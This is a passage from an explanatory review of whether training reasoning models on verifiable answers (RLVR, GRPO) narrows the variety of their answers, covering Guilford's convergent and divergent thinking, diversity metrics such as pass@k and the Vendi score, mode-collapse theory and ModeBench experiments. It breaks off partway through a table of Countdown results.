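# Convergent and divergent reasoning in large language models: does training for verifiable answers hurt open-ended work?

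## Convergent and divergent tasks, and how reasoning models are trained

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a chain of thought, its working in ordinary text, before it gives its answer. Developers train these models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and code, and the models have become very good at both. Some researchers suspect that learning to find the one answer the checker accepts has made the models worse at tasks with many good answers, such as thinking up ideas, writing fiction or tailoring a reply to a particular person.

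A *convergent task* has a single correct answer or a small set of them. For example, the only correct answer to "Solve 3x + 5 = 26" is x = 7, and a user who asks ten times wants that answer every time. A *divergent task*, also called open-ended, has many acceptable answers, and producing several different ones has value. An example is "Give me ten ideas for Priya's fortieth birthday. She has just moved to the coast, likes birds and hates surprises." Hundreds of different lists would be acceptable, but not a list of ten near-copies of a beach picnic, and no program can mark the result right or wrong. Divergent tasks still have constraints, so a surprise party would be a bad answer for Priya.

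### Where the two terms come from

The terms "convergent" and "divergent" come from the American psychologist J. P. Guilford. As a student, Guilford gave intelligence tests to children and saw that each child's abilities were uneven, which suggested that intelligence was made up of separate skills (Comrey, 1993, *Joy Paul Guilford*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences). Wartime work on selecting air crew identified about twenty-five of these skills. Conventional intelligence tests did not measure creativity, and Guilford called for research on it in a 1950 presidential address to the American Psychological Association.

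The research led to a large classification of mental abilities, with convergent and divergent production as two of its categories. In *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966*, Guilford and Hoepfner (1966) define divergent production as generating information with the stress on "variety and quantity of output from the same source". Convergent production aims at "unique or conventionally accepted best outcomes", and the question will probably determine the response completely. One of their convergent tests consists of simple equations written in geometric figures. Their divergent tests measure several quantities, and a person can score high on one and low on another. In one test, people list uses for a common brick. Fluency is the number of uses, and flexibility is the number of times the person shifts from one class of use to another, so someone who lists a wall, a house, a chimney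 and an oven does well on fluency but gets nothing for flexibility. In another test, people write titles for a short story, and only the clever ones count.

People who do well on single-answer questions do not tend to do worse on tasks that call for many answers. Guilford (1975), in *Relation of Divergent-Production Abilities to Verbal and Non-Verbal IQS*, describes an earlier study in which about 200 ninth-grade pupils took 45 divergent tests. The average correlation with IQ was 0.37 for verbal tests and 0.22 for tests with figures. The scatter plots were often triangular because some pupils with the highest IQs did poorly on the divergent tests, but pupils with the lowest IQs never did very well on them. IQ is only a rough stand-in for convergent ability, but nothing in the human data suggests a built-in trade-off. If language models have one, it more likely comes from how developers train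 them.

The psychologist Arthur Cropley later described creative work as needing both kinds of thinking. Divergent thinking produces novel ideas, and convergent thinking uses knowledge of the field to evaluate them. In the birthday case, someone might list forty ideas and then cross out the surprise party, the skydiving and everything over budget. Without that evaluation, a person's ideas are varied but don't fit the real world, though too much convergent thinking also does harm. On Cropley's account, a model could lose some variety and still do better creative work if training had made it better at evaluating its ideas.

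*Reframing Convergent and Divergent Thought for the 21st Century* argues that classifying thought by the number of correct solutions leads to inconsistencies and leaves out "honing", the repeated reworking of a single idea. For example, a poet who revises one line twenty times fits neither category well. This is a fair objection to a theory of the mind, but the number of correct solutions works better for classifying *tasks*. It largely determines whether a program can mark the answer, which is central to the dispute over reasoning models.

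Machine-learning papers adopted these terms but sometimes changed their meanings. The survey *Creativity in AI* (2024) defines convergent thinking as producing a single optimal solution and divergent thinking as conceiving several ideas that may seem unconnected, which is close to Guilford's usage. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) instead defines convergent thinking as the ability to give one response that unifies several diverse stimuli, so a good metaphor would count as convergent. The same paper warns that psychological tests designed for people often have poor external validity for language models, meaning that a high score may not predict much outside the test. For example, a model may be able to list fifty uses for a brick only because its training data contained many such lists.

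### Three meanings of "divergent"

Applied to a model, the word can refer to at least three properties.

*Sample diversity* is how much a model's answers vary when a user repeats the same question. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) call this "divergent thinking" in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, which studies vision-language models, models that take images as well as text. In some of their geometry examples, a model trained by reinforcement learning set up equations on every attempt, while the same model before that training sometimes tried candidate answers and checked them.

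*Search within a trace* is how many hypotheses a model considers inside one chain of thought. *DialogueReason* (2025) uses Guilford's terms for this, describing a single act of reasoning as alternating between opening up possibilities and narrowing them down. In *Reasoning Meets Personalization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2025) also refer to thinking within a trace. They propose that reasoning models lack the divergent thinking that personalised tasks need, though elsewhere in the paper they blame an excess of it.

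*Originality* is how unusual a single answer is compared with what people or other models produce. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) set out to reward something close to this in *Training Emergent Joint Associations*. They treat each association in a text as a small idea and have a language model grade the text for novelty, fluency, flexibility and elaboration (the amount of detail), four measures derived from Guilford's. Texts earn a high novelty grade by combining concepts that rarely occur together.

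When a paper reports that a model has become "less divergent", the reader has to check whether it measured the breadth of the model's search, the diversity of its samples, the originality of its answers or the variety within a single answer. Suppose a user asks three models, five times each, for one birthday idea for Priya. Model A considers a dozen possibilities in its chain of thought every time, including a pottery class and a night walk to hear owls, and always recommends a picnic. Its search is wide, but its samples don't vary and its answer is ordinary. Model B writes no chain of thought and, over its five replies, suggests dinner, a film, a spa voucher, bowling and a picnic. Its samples are diverse, but it shows no search and none of its ideas is original. Model C suggests every time that Priya's friends each record the dawn chorus where they live and send it to her, which is original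 but never varies. If the user asks for ten ideas in one reply, the ideas within the list can be varied even if the model gives the same list every time.

### How developers train a reasoning model

Training begins with a *base model*, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of writing. If a user asks for birthday ideas, it may list some, or it may write more questions like those on a web forum.

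In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers give the model example answers and adjust it to make each successive word of those answers more likely. If another model wrote the examples, this is called *distillation*. Many smaller reasoning models are made by distillation alone. A developer collects chains of thought from a large reasoning model and trains a small one to reproduce them. The reasoning models that Luo and colleagues tested were distilled this way from R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because no checker marked these models' own answers during training, they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of such checking.

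*Preference tuning* trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference to keep the new version from drifting too far. The marks reflect raters' taste and don't require a verifiable answer, so this stage can cover open-ended prompts too. If raters reliably prefer the picnic to the owl walk, the model becomes more likely to suggest picnics.

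The next stage is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) describes as the standard way to draw complex mathematical reasoning out of language models. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. The program may compare the final answer with a known solution or run code against tests. In the basic version, the reasoning that leads to the answer doesn't affect the mark.

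A common RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against the others sampled for the same question:

score = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take a group of eight answers, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and a wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The scores shift with the number of successes:

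| Right answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | none to score |

A correct answer has a larger effect on the model when few answers in its group are correct. If all of them are correct, the model learns nothing from the group, because every reward equals the mean. In the method Tian and colleagues describe, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's score. The algorithm multiplies the score by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and it clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1 to limit how far a single update can move the model. Developers can add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Suppose one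 of the two right answers in the example used algebra and the other used trial and error. Both would score 1.73, with no extra credit for using different methods.

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) offers a formal explanation of why a chain of thought helps with such problems. It treats a question as a choice among N possible answers and derives a bound on the error that grows as N^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions along which the inputs vary. A chain of thought splits the choice into smaller ones. The numbers of options at each step multiply to give N, but the errors only add. With d = 2, picking one answer from 1,000 in a single step gives a bound proportional to 1,000, while three steps with ten options each give 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), so more steps do not always help,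 and on a task with very few candidate answers thinking can increase the error. The derivation assumes one correct output for every input, so it describes convergent reasoning. Priya's birthday has no correct answer, and the formula does not count giving a different answer next time as a benefit.

In practice, developers skip, repeat and reorder the stages. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* follows two reinforcement-learning runs, one starting from the base model Qwen2.5-3B and the other from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was already tuned to follow instructions. Many papers call any run's starting model its "base model", so a reader who takes the term literally may credit RLVR with changes that came from earlier training.

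Those earlier changes can be large. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) cites a finding that alignment reduced the token-level entropy of Llama 2, a model family from 2023, by a factor of three to six on storytelling and idea generation. Token-level entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next words. Llama 2 predates the general use of RLVR, so RLVR cannot explain that loss. The paper's own mathematical analysis finds that GRPO, DPO and STaR, a form of self-training in which a model learns from its own correct solutions, each reduce variety in a different way. *Narrowing*, the loss of sample diversity during training, may thus have several causes in one finished model.

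### Measuring success over many tries, and measuring variety

For tasks with checkable answers, the usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, it fails all k tries with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, one try succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one of ten tries succeeds 65% of the time. A benchmark averages this success rate over many problems, so the ranking of two models can change as k grows. For example, a model might solve each of two problems with probability 0.2 before training, and afterward solve one with probability 0.9 and never solve the other. Pass@1 rises from 0.2 to 0.45, but pass@16 falls from 0.97 to 0.5 because extra tries don't help on a problem the model never solves.

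Tian and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in practice when they compared four vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on, allowing one, two or four attempts. The trained models were well ahead on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems than the trained ones with more attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, use the term diversity collapse for a rise in pass@1 together with a fall in pass@k at high k. They argue that RLVR is structurally biased against high-k scores, so a lower average can hide real gains in what the model can solve.

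Pass@k is at best an indirect measure of variety. A model that solves every problem by the same method every time has a perfect score at every k. Pass@k also requires a right answer, so it can't be used for birthday ideas. For tasks like that, researchers commonly use *embedding distance*. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 0 if they point the same way and grows as they diverge. To score a set of answers, Tian and colleagues average the distance over all pairs. In repeated runs of the original models, sets of four answers with more varied reasoning were more likely to contain a correct one. The method depends on the embedding model capturing the differences that matter, and how well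 its distances match human judgement has to be tested.

An average over pairs can also overstate how varied a model's answers are. Suppose a model gives ten answers but only two different ideas, five identical picnics and five identical owl walks, and the distance between a picnic and an owl walk is 1. Of the 45 pairs, 25 are mixed, so the average distance is 0.56, more than half of what ten entirely different ideas would score.

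The *Vendi score* addresses this by estimating an effective number of different answers. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of answers, with 1 for identical and 0 for nothing in common, and divides every entry by the number of answers. The eigenvalues of that table, which add up to 1, behave like the shares held by separate ideas. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

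Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. Ten identical answers score 1 and ten wholly different ones score 10. Five picnics and five owl walks score 2. Nine picnics and one owl walk score 1.38, since the second idea hardly ever turns up. Partial resemblance counts too: two answers with a similarity of 0.5 make 1.75 effective answers. Researchers often take the similarities from embeddings, in which case the Vendi score inherits any mistakes the embedding model makes.

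Neither measure has anything to do with quality. Ten random strings of words would be very diverse.

### Three comparisons to keep apart

The cleanest way to find out what a training stage does is to test a model before and after it, with the same prompts and sampling settings. Any difference then comes from that stage or from the particular data and settings its developers used, so the result may not apply to other pipelines. If RLVR only slightly reduces variety in a model that has been through preference tuning, the earlier stage may have already removed most of it.

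Comparing a *reasoning model with an ordinary model* is more practical, because it shows which of two finished products does a job better. But it is poor evidence about causes, because the models may differ in their starting point, their data and several stages of training. They may also be run at different settings. Luo and colleagues ran their ordinary Llama model at a temperature of 0 and the reasoning model at 0.6. Temperature controls how readily a model chooses a word other than the most likely next one, and at 0 it almost never does, so those runs could not show which model has greater sample diversity.

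Many recent models have a *thinking mode* that users can switch on or off. Singh and colleagues, for instance, describe running their models both in the standard way and with reasoning tokens turned off. Because the weights (the numbers set by training) are the same in both modes, this comparison isolates the effect of writing a chain of thought before answering. Switching thinking off does not undo the training, so a model that RLVR has narrowed may be just as narrow in either mode.

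In an invented example, twenty birthday ideas from a model have a Vendi score of 8 before RLVR and 4 afterwards, whether thinking is on or off. A rival company's ordinary model, which has had heavy preference tuning, scores 3. Three studies could correctly report different results from these scores. A before-and-after study would show that RLVR halved the variety, a study that switched thinking on and off would show no effect, and a comparison of the two companies' models would show that the reasoning model's ideas were more varied.

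## Theory: why a right-or-wrong reward can favour one solution

Suppose a model in training solves 3x + 5 = 26 by algebra on some attempts and by trying out numbers on others. Each method is a *solution mode*, meaning a distinct correct answer or a distinct route to one, whatever its wording. Since RLVR gives no extra credit for variety, a model that always used algebra would get the same reward as one that split its attempts evenly. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove that any model giving only correct answers gets the maximum reward, however it divides its probability among them. Dymetman (2026) makes the same point in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. So if RLVR makes a model favour one method, the cause must lie in how training turns a partly wrong model into a right one.

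### Two correct answers under the plain gradient

The simplest way to study this is to replace the language model with a short table of possible answers to one question. Each answer i has an adjustable number, its logit zᵢ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Let answers 1 and 2 be right and everything else wrong, so that the mean reward R is p₁ + p₂. The plain policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to its effect on R. For an answer with reward rᵢ, that effect is

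∂R/∂zᵢ = pᵢ (rᵢ − R)

The factor (rᵢ − R) is the same for both right answers, but pᵢ is not. It appears because a change in a logit does more for a common answer than for a rare one. Adding 0.1 to the logit of an answer with probability 0.3 raises that probability by about two percentage points. The same addition to an answer with probability 0.001 raises it by about a hundredth of a point. The steepest way to raise the reward therefore leans on whichever right answer is already common. Since ln(p₁/p₂) equals z₁ − z₂, the ratio of the two changes at the rate

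d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − R)

If answer 1 is ahead, its lead grows for as long as the model still makes mistakes.

Take a model that solves the equation by algebra with probability 0.3, by trial and error with probability 0.2, and gets it wrong with probability 0.5. Algebra starts with 60% of the correct answers. In one step of size 1, the logits change by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for algebra, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for trial and error, and 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 for the wrong answer. The new probabilities are about 36%, 23% and 41%, and algebra's share of the correct answers is 61.2%. Repeating the calculation in much smaller steps gives the first row of this table:

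| Algebra's share of correct answers when the model is right … of the time | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, one possible wrong answer | 60% | 64% | 69% | 83% | 93% |
| Plain gradient, very many rare wrong answers | 60% | 74% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| Natural gradient | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The second row is closer to a real question, which has countless possible wrong answers. Each wrong answer is so rare that the gradient hardly changes its logit, so nearly all the improvement comes from raising the logits of the right answers, especially the most common one.

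In the first row, algebra's share rises nine points as accuracy goes from 50% to 90%, and another 24 as accuracy goes from 90% to 99.9%. Training on a question the model already answers well can therefore remove a lot of variety while adding very little accuracy. This fits a finding, cited by Lochab and colleagues, that easy prompts with high success rates cause the strongest concentration.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies every update for a question by the same number. With large groups, and ignoring clipping, the model therefore follows the same path at a different speed.

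Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule for answers with any rewards. They conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially. The exponential rate is too fast for equal rewards, because the factor (1 − R) shrinks as the model improves. The ratio keeps growing but more and more slowly, so a training run of ordinary length may stop well short of total collapse.

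### Training that keeps the ratio

The last row of the table uses the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of by how far the logits move. This removes the extra factor of pᵢ. The probabilities then follow

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − R)

and ln(p₁/p₂) changes at the rate r₁ − r₂, which is zero. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, it uses algebra on 59.4% of attempts and trial and error on 39.6%. The reward and the starting point are the same as before, so the narrowing in the first two rows comes from the update rule. A real language model has no separate logit for each whole answer. It shares its weights across words and questions, and neither equation describes its training exactly.

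A penalty for drifting from a reference model also favours the original ratio. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution to this problem. The best possible model gives each answer y a probability

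p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

where p_ref is its probability under the reference model. With a right-or-wrong reward, every correct answer gets the same multiplier. If β is 0.2176, the multiplier is 99, and the weights for algebra, trial and error and the wrong answer become 29.7, 19.8 and 0.5. Dividing by their total of 50 gives 59.4%, 39.6% and 1%. A smaller β leaves fewer wrong answers but has no effect on the 60:40 ratio.

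That is where training would end if it ran to completion. At the first step the model is still identical to its reference, so the penalty is zero and the ratio shifts towards algebra just as it did without one. The penalty pulls the ratio back only later. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar table with several equally good options and one bad one. It proves that the plain policy gradient with a KL penalty converges to probabilities proportional to the starting ones, and that without the penalty both it and GRPO converge on a single option. A run that stops early may never reach those proportional probabilities, and some developers leave the penalty out.

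Dymetman points out that a network may also be unable to represent the ideal solution. That solution is the base model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers kept in the same proportions, but no ordinary language model can give every wrong answer a probability of exactly zero. The best solution the network can represent may produce a much narrower range of answers. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates in a toy problem with three right answers. One is right 93% of the time and spreads its right answers almost as the base model does. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer on 88% of attempts. For any β below about 0.064, the second scores higher on the penalised objective. Reducing β to remove the last errors can therefore favour a model that mostly repeats one right answer.

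Some variety is also lost because the model learns which methods work better. The derivation treats each mode as always right, but methods differ in how often they succeed. Suppose a model splits 100 attempts equally between two methods, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. Filtering out the failures leaves 45 successes from the first and 30 from the second. This is another 60:40 split, but it comes from the difference in success rates, with no feedback from popularity.

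### What happens when the model samples only a few answers

The equations so far average exactly over everything the model might write. Real training samples only a small group of answers, and a mode that doesn't appear in the group gets no reinforcement. With groups of eight, a mode with probability 0.2 is missing from 17% of groups, and one with probability 0.01 is missing from 92%. Each time, the right answers that did appear become more likely and the missing mode becomes less likely.

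Sampling can also break a tie between methods. If a model uses two methods equally often, four correct answers in a group will split evenly between them only three times in eight. In the other groups, one method gets more reinforcement by luck, and from then on the plain gradient favours it. Lochab and colleagues demonstrated this with a small simulated model that had three correct outputs. GRPO concentrated probability on whichever one began more likely, or on an arbitrary one if all the outputs began equally likely. Sinha and colleagues found a similar result on a two-dimensional grid with four symmetrical high-reward regions, where GRPO put most of its probability on one region even with an entropy bonus (an extra reward for spreading probability out).

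Lochab and colleagues describe the loss of a mode as irreversible once its probability falls far below one divided by the group size. "Very unlikely to reverse" would be more accurate, since a softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero and a lucky draw could still revive the mode. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that as a mode becomes rare, its chance of being drawn and its expected contribution to the gradient both approach zero. The paper also introduces a benchmark to measure the effect in language models.

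Even when updates preserve the ratio on average, chance can shift it in any one run. Biologists call this process genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no advantage can take over a small population because of chance differences in who reproduces. Under pure drift, algebra would end up as the only method in about 60% of training runs, matching its starting share, and trial and error in the other 40%. With the plain gradient's feedback added, algebra should take over in more than 60% of runs. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by repeating a run many times and counting how often each method takes over.

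### Why GX-Chen and colleagues say the objective is designed to collapse

For right-or-wrong rewards, the KL-penalised objective doesn't make an uneven split any worse, but it never corrects one either. The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper seems to conflict with their own 60:40 result because they call a trained model diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. If the reference model uses algebra fifteen times as often as trial and error, the ideal trained model does too, and by their standard it has collapsed.

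The objective is much harsher when rewards differ. For two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, the ratio in the ideal solution is

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = exp((reward(y₁) − reward(y₂))/β)

With β at 0.001, a value the paper calls common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer about 10⁴³ times as likely. Suppose a reward model (a second model trained to predict people's ratings) scores a picnic for Priya at 0.9 and an owl walk at 0.8. Training to completion would eliminate the owl walk, even though many people would be happy with either. A checker that accepted both would have left the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

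GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it for a random number that was either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing a single number. Most ended on 1, the more likely answer from the start. The ideal solution would have kept the starting ratio between the two numbers, with 1 still more likely, but some runs ended on 2. Feedback and sampling luck explain those runs better than the objective does.

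Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation, pays a bonus for good answers that the reference model finds unlikely. It picks a likely good answer as an anchor and gives every other good answer y an extra

β × (ln p_ref(anchor) − ln p_ref(y))

In the two-method example, trial and error would earn 1.088 instead of 1, and the ideal model would use each method on 49.6% of attempts. In the number experiment, many runs with this bonus produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

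Lochab and colleagues prove that if some correct answers stop being acceptable, an even split keeps the most probability on the remaining ones in the worst case. For instance, suppose a model uses algebra for 83% of its correct answers and another method for 17%. If a teacher bans algebra, 17% of those answers are still accepted, compared with 50% for a model with an even split.

### Distributional Creative Reasoning

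In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Luyten and van der Schaar describe several training methods in one framework, called Distributional Creative Reasoning. It treats training on one question as a flow of probability among all the chains of thought the model could write. The flow follows the natural gradient, and each training algorithm assigns a score to every chain. If two correct chains have the same score, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change.

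The framework's predictions changed between the preprint and the version published at AISTATS, a machine-learning and statistics conference:

| Algorithm | Preprint: what happens among correct answers | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | The larger mode takes over | The larger mode takes over |
| GRPO | The ratio holds on average, then drifts by chance | The larger mode takes over |
| DPO | All modes become equally likely | Ratios return toward those of the reference model |

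According to the preprint, DPO would therefore move a model from 60:40 to 50:50, while according to the published version the model would stay at 60:40 if that was the reference ratio. The new prediction for GRPO agrees with the two-mode derivation and with Lochab and colleagues. Because it applies to exact averages, it also means that GRPO narrows a model even without bad luck in sampling.

STaR trains a model on its own correct solutions, and its predicted effect depends on how that training is modelled. In the preprint, the log-ratio of two correct modes changes at the rate (p₁ − p₂)/R. This rate does not fade as the model becomes accurate, so the more probable mode keeps gaining even after the model stops making mistakes. But if the model perfectly fitted a very large collection of its correct solutions in each round, it would reproduce their 60:40 ratio. Whether STaR narrows a real model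 therefore depends on how closely each round fits the data and how many solutions it collects.

As a remedy, the framework adds two terms for variety to the training objective:

expected reward + a × H − b × Q − β × KL

H is the Shannon entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many texts. Q is the average similarity between two answers drawn from the model, measured by a function the paper calls a creativity kernel. Entropy alone doesn't distinguish a new method from a new wording. Suppose a model has six equally likely solutions, where five use the same algebra in different words and one uses trial and error. Its entropy is the maximum for six texts. If similarity is 1 within a method and 0 between methods, Q is (5/6)² + (1/6)² = 0.72, and an even split between the methods would lower it to 0.5. The second term therefore rewards the even split.

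In the practical version, only correct answers count toward Q, since otherwise the model could gain by producing new kinds of wrong answers. The weight b also can't be too large. With two equally likely and completely different methods, the penalty on each correct answer equals b, so at b = 1 it cancels the reward for being right. Luyten and van der Schaar prove that under suitable conditions training converges to a single, stable and varied mix of answers. But the proof doesn't supply the similarity function, so for most tasks someone would have to decide which differences between answers matter.

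### From trained questions to open-ended tasks

These results all concern questions in the training set that have several correct answers. The preprint of *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* defines creativity as keeping "a diverse portfolio of high-utility reasoning strategies", which fits a mathematician looking for another proof better than it fits a poet. In the table model every question has its own logits, so training on equations would not change how varied the ideas for Priya's birthday are.

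Real models use the same weights for solving equations and answering requests about birthdays, so the narrowing could spread. RLVR might sharpen next-word probabilities in general, teach a habit of taking the most familiar approach to any request, or make changes that hardly matter outside mathematics. The theory's equations do not show which of these is more likely. The claim that RLVR harms poems or personal advice therefore also assumes that narrowing spreads to prompts the model never trained on, and only comparisons of real models before and after RLVR can test that assumption.

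GX-Chen and colleagues tested open-ended chat, but they trained Qwen3-1.7B directly on chat prompts, with scores from a reward model. Their test therefore can't show whether training on mathematics would have had the same effect. The results were also mixed. After ordinary GRPO, an embedding-based measure of diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193, but the average number of functionally different answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, and the variety of wording rose.

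Preference tuning can train on open-ended prompts directly, so it can make a model's poems more alike without any narrowing carrying over from mathematics. If a finished model writes similar poems, preference tuning may be the cause, even if RLVR narrowed the range of its mathematical solutions.

The theory also gives little information about how widely a model searches within one chain of thought. An "answer" in these equations is the entire text, including the working, so the answer that comes to dominate could be a long chain that tries algebra, then trial and error, and checks one against the other. The model would then give nearly the same response every time, but consider more possibilities on each attempt than it did before training.

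## Training experiments: what happens to varied correct answers

The theory predicts that RLVR will push a model towards one of several equally good solutions. To test this on a real language model, researchers need questions with more than one correct answer and a reliable way to tell those answers apart. Embedding distance can be large between two answers that use the same method but different wording, so it is not reliable enough.

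### ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark called ModeBench, in which a program checks each answer and also identifies its solution mode. It has five kinds of problem, or domains:

| Domain | Task | Correct answers count as different if they have … | Known modes per problem, easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match | different colourings | 6.3 |
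| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | different calculations, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | different lists of divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | Pick steps from a menu to solve an equation | different intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet dietary limits | different sets of ingredients | 18.2 |

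The number of different correct answers in, say, eight tries is a flawed measure of variety because it also rises when a model simply becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two modes, while another is always right but uses the same mode 90% of the time. In eight tries, the first gives 0.67 different correct answers on average and the second gives 1.57, even though the first divides its correct answers more evenly.

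ModeBench avoids this problem with *pairwise correct-mode diversity* (PCMD), the chance that two correct answers to the same question use different modes:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use mode c. The first model scores 0.5 and the second 0.18. Dividing 1 by (1 − PCMD) gives an effective number of modes, which is 2 for the first model and 1.22 for the second. PCMD needs at least two correct answers to a question, so the average after training may include questions that the model could not solve before. That could shift the score even if the model's habits on the old questions stayed the same.

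In the main experiment, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on each domain separately. They used GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO, and MaxRL, which gives more weight to rare successes. Each run made eight passes over 384 problems and sampled sixteen answers to a problem at a time, and they repeated every run with five random seeds. On 128 new problems from the same domain, PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and domain. The drop was starkest in Python, where the model solved 73 of the 128 problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO. Two smaller models showed the same pattern.

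Once a model had narrowed, changing the sampling settings did little to widen it again. The researchers took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters that they had trained with Dr. GRPO, and ran it at six temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. On graph colouring, its PCMD never rose above 0.021, or about 1.02 effective modes. (Re:Max, the remedy they propose, makes the model rehearse one saved example of each mode it has found.)

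This experiment tested the same model before and after RLVR, so it is direct evidence for the predicted narrowing. But the model was prompted to answer without showing any working, so the experiment measured the variety of final answers and did not test search within a reasoning trace.

### Hosted models on the same problems

The same team also tested seven models that companies offer online, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On graph-colouring problems at the third of ModeBench's five levels, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but eight tries at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two correct answers to the same problem matched 95.1% of the time. They would have matched about 19% of the time if the model had spread its answers evenly.

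Making 512 attempts at each of 32 problems raised the average to only 1.72 colourings. On Python problems at that level, 512 attempts found an average of 1.34 of roughly 355 possible modes. Answers to PantryPlan problems were more varied, covering five to seven of about 16 known sets of ingredients. Across the domains and levels where the team could compare the seven models, the effective number of modes ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

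Some much weaker models had more varied correct answers. Among models with under 2 billion parameters, the most varied solved 27% of its problems and had a PCMD of 0.57, while the hosted models answered 99% correctly and had an average PCMD of 0.23. This comparison does not show RLVR's effect at a large scale, because the team had no copies of the hosted models from before RLVR.

The wording of the prompt also affects how varied correct answers are. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed hints about the order of operations from some MathIR problems, the number of modes in eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol rose by about 0.87, from close to one per problem to nearly two.

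Switching off reasoning had no consistent effect on variety, though all five models in this test solved fewer problems without it. PCMD fell from 0.226 to 0.145 for GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 0.154 to 0.364 for Grok 4.3 and from 0.293 to 0.426 for Kimi K3, and hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.8.

A model that always gives the same valid colouring is enough for someone who needs only one. Asking two different models can produce more alternatives, because each tends to settle on different answers. For every pair of hosted models, four answers from each contained more modes than eight answers from either one alone did on average.

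### Routes that a model stops starting

A program can list every valid solution to a Countdown problem, which makes Countdown useful for finding out where variety disappears. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li used it to test whether a trained model has forgotten how to carry out the alternative solutions or can still carry them out but never begins them.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested saved copies of the model on 150 new problems. Coverage in this table is the share of all valid solutions that turned up in 320 tries:

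| Copy of the model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
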